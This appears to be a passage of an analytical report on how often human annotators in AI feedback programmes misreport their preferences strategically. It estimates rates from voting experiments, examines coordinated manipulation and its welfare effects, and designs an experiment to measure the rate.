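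They also compared this with falsifying answers, assuming the organiser knows every judgment. When replacing judgments could reverse the majority on a single reply without affecting the others, it took twice as many replaced judgments as falsified ones. In about a quarter of the 120 problems they examined, no honest assignment could produce the desired result.

A developer can limit the organiser's influence by setting some assignments without looking at past judgments. When Liu and colleagues set half of them this way, the gap for videos fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, with no loss of feedback. They also required each person to judge a set mix of content. Compared with arbitrary groupings, this narrowed the gap for videos by about 2 points, but it didn't reliably help with chatbot replies.

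At the college-admissions company, a manager who wanted shorter answers could send most questions about financial aid to well-off customers and most questions about essays to poorer ones. Every customer would do the same amount of work, and the company could truthfully report that a fifth of its feedback came from poor families. An auditor would have to check which questions those families had answered to detect the problem.

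## Estimating the rate and its effect for a given feedback programme

Probably between 0.6% and 3.4% of participants misreport strategically in a programme of isolated annotators. The figure could be 10% to 20% in a panel whose members can watch the votes come in, and no experiment gives a safe upper limit for an organised group. The first two estimates multiply the rate at which people in laboratory studies misreport when they have an opportunity by an assumed share of participants who have one, because nobody seems to have measured that share in a real programme. A developer can replace the assumed share with its own data.

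### Five steps to an estimate

1. Choose one group of people and one kind of question. Paid annotators and invited school counsellors need separate estimates, and so do questions about recipes and questions about abortion.
2. Estimate what share of the group has an opportunity to gain from a false answer.
3. Take the conditional rate from the experiment or election that most resembles the programme.
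4. Multiply the two.
5. Estimate baseline insincerity separately and report it next to the result, without adding it in.

The second step depends on what counts as an opportunity. Under the strict definition in Veselova's *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?* (2016), a voter who has seen only a poll has an incentive to misreport if she knows that a false answer can't leave her worse off and might leave her better off. Dora wouldn't qualify unless she was sure how Emil and Faye would vote, because her false ranking could backfire. A looser definition considers only the rare cases where one answer decides the result, and counts everyone who would do better on average across those cases by answering falsely. Eggers and Vivyan used a definition like this when they found that 32% of British voters could benefit from an insincere vote. The looser definition suits large programmes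 better, since almost nobody in them can be sure of changing anything.

A company could estimate the share from a pilot. It would ask a few hundred people how much they like each option, draw many random pools from their answers, and keep the pools in which two options nearly tie. For each person, it would then check whether some false answer does better on average than the sincere one. The pools should include some insincere answers. Eggers and Nowacki, in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, allow for both an uncertain result and other voters who aren't sincere.

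For the third step, the main question is what participants can see:

| What participants can see | Closest evidence | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| Little about other people's answers | Committee players who knew only the others' preferences | 11–17% |
| Other people's answers, in a small panel | Committee players who also saw the votes | About 50% |
| Running totals, in a large vote on something they care about | German voters whose favourite was out of contention | About 35% |
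| Instructions from an organiser | None | No safe figure |

The first row probably overstates the rate for someone like Katya, who has to guess what the others want.

Existing feedback data gives a rough idea of baseline insincerity. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same person had scored nearly the same material twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. One PRISM annotator scored three chatbot greetings in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words.

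Nobody gains from scoring a greeting three different ways, so strategy can't explain the inconsistency. But these percentages shouldn't be added to the strategic rate. They are percentages of score pairs, not of people, and some annotators may have sincerely changed their minds.

### Obstacles the laboratory rate already includes

It is tempting to estimate how many people have the skill to find a useful lie, the willingness to tell it and the belief that it will count, and then to multiply these shares together. If half of annotators have each one, the calculation for people with an opportunity might look like this:

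14% × 50% × 50% × 50% = 1.75%

This is wrong because the 14% already reflects all three obstacles. The players who couldn't find the right ranking, didn't want to lie or thought it wouldn't work are among the 86% who didn't try to get a better result that way. The calculation removes them a second time, which makes the estimate eight times too low.

The developer should adjust the laboratory rate only for differences between the programme and the laboratory. Suppose a test shows that 60% of laboratory players can find a useful false ranking when asked, but only 30% of annotators can. The developer should then multiply the laboratory rate by 30/60, or one half, not by 30%.

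An estimate can also count the opportunity share twice. Among committee players who saw the others' votes, the misreporting rate was 51% for those who could gain from it and 33% for all of them. Only the 51% should be multiplied by the opportunity share, because the 33% already includes the players who had nothing to gain.

### Isolated annotators and panels with a live tally

We assume that 5% to 20% of isolated annotators have an opportunity to gain by misreporting. This is lower than the British 32% because pairwise questions and good candidate answers leave less room for a false ranking like Dora's. If 11–17% of those annotators take the opportunity, as in the committee experiment, the overall rate is about 0.6% (5% × 11%) to 3.4% (20% × 17%), or about 6 to 34 people in a programme with 1,000 annotators.

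For a panel that chooses among a few competing proposals and sees a live tally, a reasonable opportunity share is 20% to 40%, which includes the British figure. With a conditional rate of 50%, the overall rate is 10% to 20%. If the panel is really a large public vote, the German conditional rate of 35% is a better choice and gives an overall rate of 7% to 14%. The opportunity share should also exclude people who vote before the tally is informative. If they make up half the panel, the estimate falls by about half.

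### Why organised groups need a separate estimate

Kube and Puppe suggest an upper bound of one half for people who manipulate a vote on their own. An organiser can push the rate higher by telling members exactly what to submit. If a school counsellors' association supplies 150 of a programme's 1,000 participants and 80% of them follow its instructions, the association alone produces an overall misreporting rate of 12%, or 15% if all of them follow.

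Voting rules are also almost always easier for a coalition to manipulate than for one person, according to Veselova (2023). The exception is a rule that adds up points, such as the Borda count, when voters know only who is winning. The chance of manipulation is then the same for both.

Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, calculated what ten coordinated voters could achieve under the Borda count without seeing anyone else's ballot. The group knew only the general pattern of preferences, as it might from a good survey. In one simulation, voters ranked six options and broadly agreed on the order, with a fair amount of variation. The group wanted the option that was second most popular overall:

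| Sincere voters | Chance that the ten voters change the result in their favour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 68% |
| 200 | 41% |
| 300 | 25% |
| 400 | 13% |
| 500 | 8% |
| 600 | 5% |

Earlier research suggested that, to succeed, a group needs roughly as many members as the square root of the number of sincere voters, or 20 members for 400 sincere voters. A group of half that size still succeeded about one time in eight. The popularity of the group's preferred option mattered as much as numbers did. When the group wanted the third most popular option, its chance of success fell from 41% with 100 sincere voters to 7% with 200.

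A developer should estimate an organised group's contribution from its size and discipline, neither of which the developer can control in a programme that anyone can join.

### Which inputs matter most

Take a middle case for isolated annotators, with an opportunity share of 10% and a conditional rate of 14%. The overall rate is 1.4%. Changing the inputs gives these results:

| Change | Overall rate |
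|---|---|
| Conditional rate of 11% or 17% | 1.1% or 1.7% |
| Conditional rate of 8% or 24% | 0.8% or 2.4% |
| Opportunity share of 5% or 20% | 0.7% or 2.8% |
| Participants see each other's answers (conditional rate of 50%) | 5% |
| The same, with an opportunity share of 30% | 15% |
| Cautious misreports also count (conditional rate of 61%) | 6.1% |

The second row allows for sampling error in the 11–17% figure, which comes from only ten people out of 72. The true rate among similar players could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 24%. The opportunity share is still the less certain input, because its range of 5% to 20% is a judgment and could be wrong. A pilot that measured this share would improve the estimate more than another laboratory experiment on the conditional rate.

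The last row adds the players who backed the likely winner to protect their second choice. Few isolated annotators know enough about the other annotators to do this, so 6.1% is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. This strategy matters more for participants who know what most people want.

Showing participants each other's answers raises the misreporting rate more than any change to the other assumptions in the estimate for isolated annotators. Whether participants see each other's answers is also the only input the developer controls.

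### How far the false answers move the result

Suppose a share e of annotators do what Dora did and move their favourite's main rival from second place to last among n options. In second place, the rival beats n − 2 of its n − 1 opponents. In last place it beats none. Across all annotators, the share of comparisons that it wins therefore falls by:

e × (n − 2) / (n − 1)

With four options and 3% of annotators, the fall is 3% × 2/3, or 2 percentage points. With ten options it is 2.7 percentage points, and it never exceeds 3 points. With two options it is zero, because second place is already last.

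In the pool of 300 annotators who shared Dora's, Emil's and Faye's preferences, answer b won 78% of its comparisons and a won 67%. If nine people (3%) bury b, it still wins 76% and stays well ahead. It loses first place only when more than one annotator in six buries it. That could happen in a panel with an overall misreporting rate of 20% if all the misreporters buried b.

The formula relies on several assumptions:

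- Everyone judges every pair equally often, and the scores follow the number of wins.
- All the misreporters have the same favourite and the same rival. If half of them bury b to help a and the other half bury a to help b, the gap between the two doesn't change.
- Everyone else is sincere.
- The reward model scores each answer separately, which a real neural network doesn't.

Cautious misreports can change the result as much. If someone swaps her first and second choices among four options, the first loses a win and the second gains one, so the gap between them changes by as much as if she had buried the rival. But such swaps mostly enlarge an existing lead.

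A 2-point shift can change which answer wins only when the contest is close. If the leads of top answers over their runners-up were spread evenly between 0 and 30 points, a 2-point shift could reverse at most one contest in 15. Some contests are far closer. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing just two of 57,477 human votes changed which model came first on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena. In another dataset, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing two random ones would rarely have this effect.

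Ordinary inconsistency may distort feedback more than strategic misreporting does. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, though this may be partly because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, though removing the same number at random would also have changed some verdicts. Even so, a developer who expects 1% or 2% of annotators to be strategic should probably check for inconsistency first.

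### When strategic answers make the result better

A false answer can improve the shared result, because a sincere ranking doesn't show how strongly someone feels. Suppose 40 low-income students and 60 richer ones rank three proposals for the college-admissions assistant under the Borda count. The proposals are worth this much to each student:

| Proposal | Low-income student | Richer student |
|---|---|---|
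| Explain the Pell Grant in full | 10 | 2 |
| Mention it in one line | 2 | 3 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 |

If everyone is sincere, the one-line mention wins 160 points to 140, even though it is worth 260 to the students in total and the full explanation would be worth 520. Low-income students gain a lot if they can bury the one-line mention, while richer students gain little by burying the full explanation. If 30 low-income students and five richer ones do this, the full explanation wins 135 to 130.

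*The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) tested this idea in simulated elections with 201 voters and three candidates. The voters had unreliable information about one another and misreported their preferences when they expected to gain enough by it. In most versions of the simulation, the candidate with the highest total value to voters won more often than when everyone was sincere. This was true when 10% to 12% of votes were strategic, which is close to the estimated rate for a panel with a live tally, and also when some types of voter never voted strategically.

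The benefit of strategic voting depends on who misreports and why. It was largest when people who ranked the candidates in a certain order also tended to feel strongly about them, as the low-income students do. Strategic voting lowered total value when about 60% of votes were strategic and the strength of people's feelings had little to do with their rankings. Burying a rival, as Dora did, helped only if rankings and strength of feeling were strongly linked, while abandoning a hopeless favourite for an acceptable second choice helped either way. Strategic voting also made the candidate who could beat each of the others head to head less likely to win, so someone who cares more about majorities than total value could reasonably reject Lehtinen's conclusion.

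The outcome can be bad when only one side is strategic. Suppose the low-income students value the one-line mention at 9 and the richer ones value it at 10, with everything else as before. The one-line mention is now worth 960 in total and the full explanation still 520. If an organiser persuades 21 low-income students to bury the one-line mention and nobody responds, the worse proposal wins. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) describes a similar result by Chen and Yang, who modelled American primary elections in which supporters of a rival party may vote. The outcome was worst when only the rival party's supporters were strategic and best when everyone was.

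Ianovski and colleagues simulated small panels in which one person voted strategically, knowing how everyone else would vote, and the rest voted sincerely. The strategic voting almost always lowered welfare. With preferences taken from real figure-skating judges, who mostly agreed on the best skater, one manipulator remained a threat under the Borda count until there were about 50 voters.

Lu and colleagues found much smaller losses. With ten manipulators and 100 sincere voters, the average loss was at most about 4%, and with 500 sincere voters it was close to 0.1%. The manipulators mostly succeeded in electing an option that was already popular, so the other voters lost little.

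These two results conflict with Lehtinen's less than they seem, because the studies measure welfare differently. Lu and colleagues use an option's Borda score among the sincere voters, and Ianovski and colleagues use the Borda score as one of three measures. Sincere Borda voting maximises that score, so a false ballot can only lower it. In the first Pell Grant example, the winner's score on the students' true preferences falls from 160 to 140, while the winner's total value to them doubles. Developers who care about the strength of people's preferences should give more weight to Lehtinen's approach, although it requires them to compare how much different people care.

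Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016), in *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, avoid that comparison by counting how many people gain. They assume that groups keep adjusting their votes until no group can improve its own result. In a large electorate with three options, when strategy changes the winner, between half and two thirds of voters prefer the new winner, both under the Borda count and when each person votes for one option. This is because a majority that preferred the old winner could have voted together to bring it back. The result is a reason to worry less about strategy only if all sides can organise and respond, and most feedback programmes don't give the losing side that chance.

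A developer should weigh these effects against how much strategyproof training can reduce welfare. When annotators act alone, misreporting changes win rates by a percentage point or two, so removing every opportunity to misreport could easily do more harm than the false answers.

### Measuring a programme's own rate

The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues is a useful template. Participants first listened for five minutes as they normally would, which gave a baseline for each person, and only then did the researchers tell them what the algorithm learned from. A separate random assignment determined whether people expected personal recommendations or thought the study was only learning what the general population likes. The second group expected no recommendations, so their position was closer to that of someone training a shared model. They used the like and dislike buttons 3.6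 fewer times per session than the first group.

The researchers also checked whether participants were just doing what the instructions seemed to ask. People who expected personal recommendations clicked more on other controls, such as pause, although nobody had told them these mattered. Self-reports were less informative. Afterwards, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions, but this figure includes people who had received no new information.

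This design measures how much average behaviour changes, not how many people lie. A feedback programme could find that out by asking people the same question twice and changing only whether a false answer can help:

1. In the first round, participants rank the proposals. The company tells them, truthfully, that these answers won't affect the assistant. The rankings show who would have an opportunity.
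2. In the second round, everyone sees the same tally from an earlier vote and ranks the proposals again. The company randomly assigns participants to two groups and trains a separate assistant for each group to use.
3. It tells one group that the proposal with the most points will win. It tells the other that it will draw one participant at random and adopt her first choice. A false first choice can't help anyone in the second group.
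4. Among people with an opportunity, the company compares how many in each group make the change that would help under the points rule, such as ranking the rival last.

Changes of mind, carelessness and a wish to teach the AI fairness should affect both groups about equally, so the difference estimates the conditional rate. The first round supplies the opportunity share. (The random draw isn't a perfect control, because people may feel more responsible when one person's answer settles everything. A third group whose answers never affect an assistant would help to check for this.)

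The test needs a lot of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many:

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares who make the predicted change in the two groups. Suppose 10% do so when it can't help:

| Comparison | Share when it can help | People needed per group | Total participants |
|---|---|---|---|
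| People with an opportunity, no tally (10% of participants) | 24% | 110 | 2,200 |
| The same, but the conditional rate is half as high | 17% | 371 | 7,420 |
| People with an opportunity, live tally (30% of participants) | 60% | About 11 | About 75 |
| All participants, no tally | 11.4% | 7,650 | 15,300 |

In the rows without a tally, participants learn nothing about the earlier vote. The last row shows why the first round is useful. Including people with nothing to gain reduces the difference from 14 percentage points to 1.4, and a company that can't set them aside needs about seven times as many participants.

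Some participants will also drop out or fail attention checks. Cen and colleagues excluded 93 of their 750. At that rate, a company that needs 2,200 usable participants would need to recruit about 2,500.

Detecting strategic misreporting takes fewer participants than measuring it precisely. With 110 people per group, an observed difference of 14 points has a margin of error of about 10 points. Halving that margin takes about 420 people per group, or 8,400 in total. A smaller company could start with the live-tally version, which needs few participants and should show whether its users misreport when they have a clear reason to.
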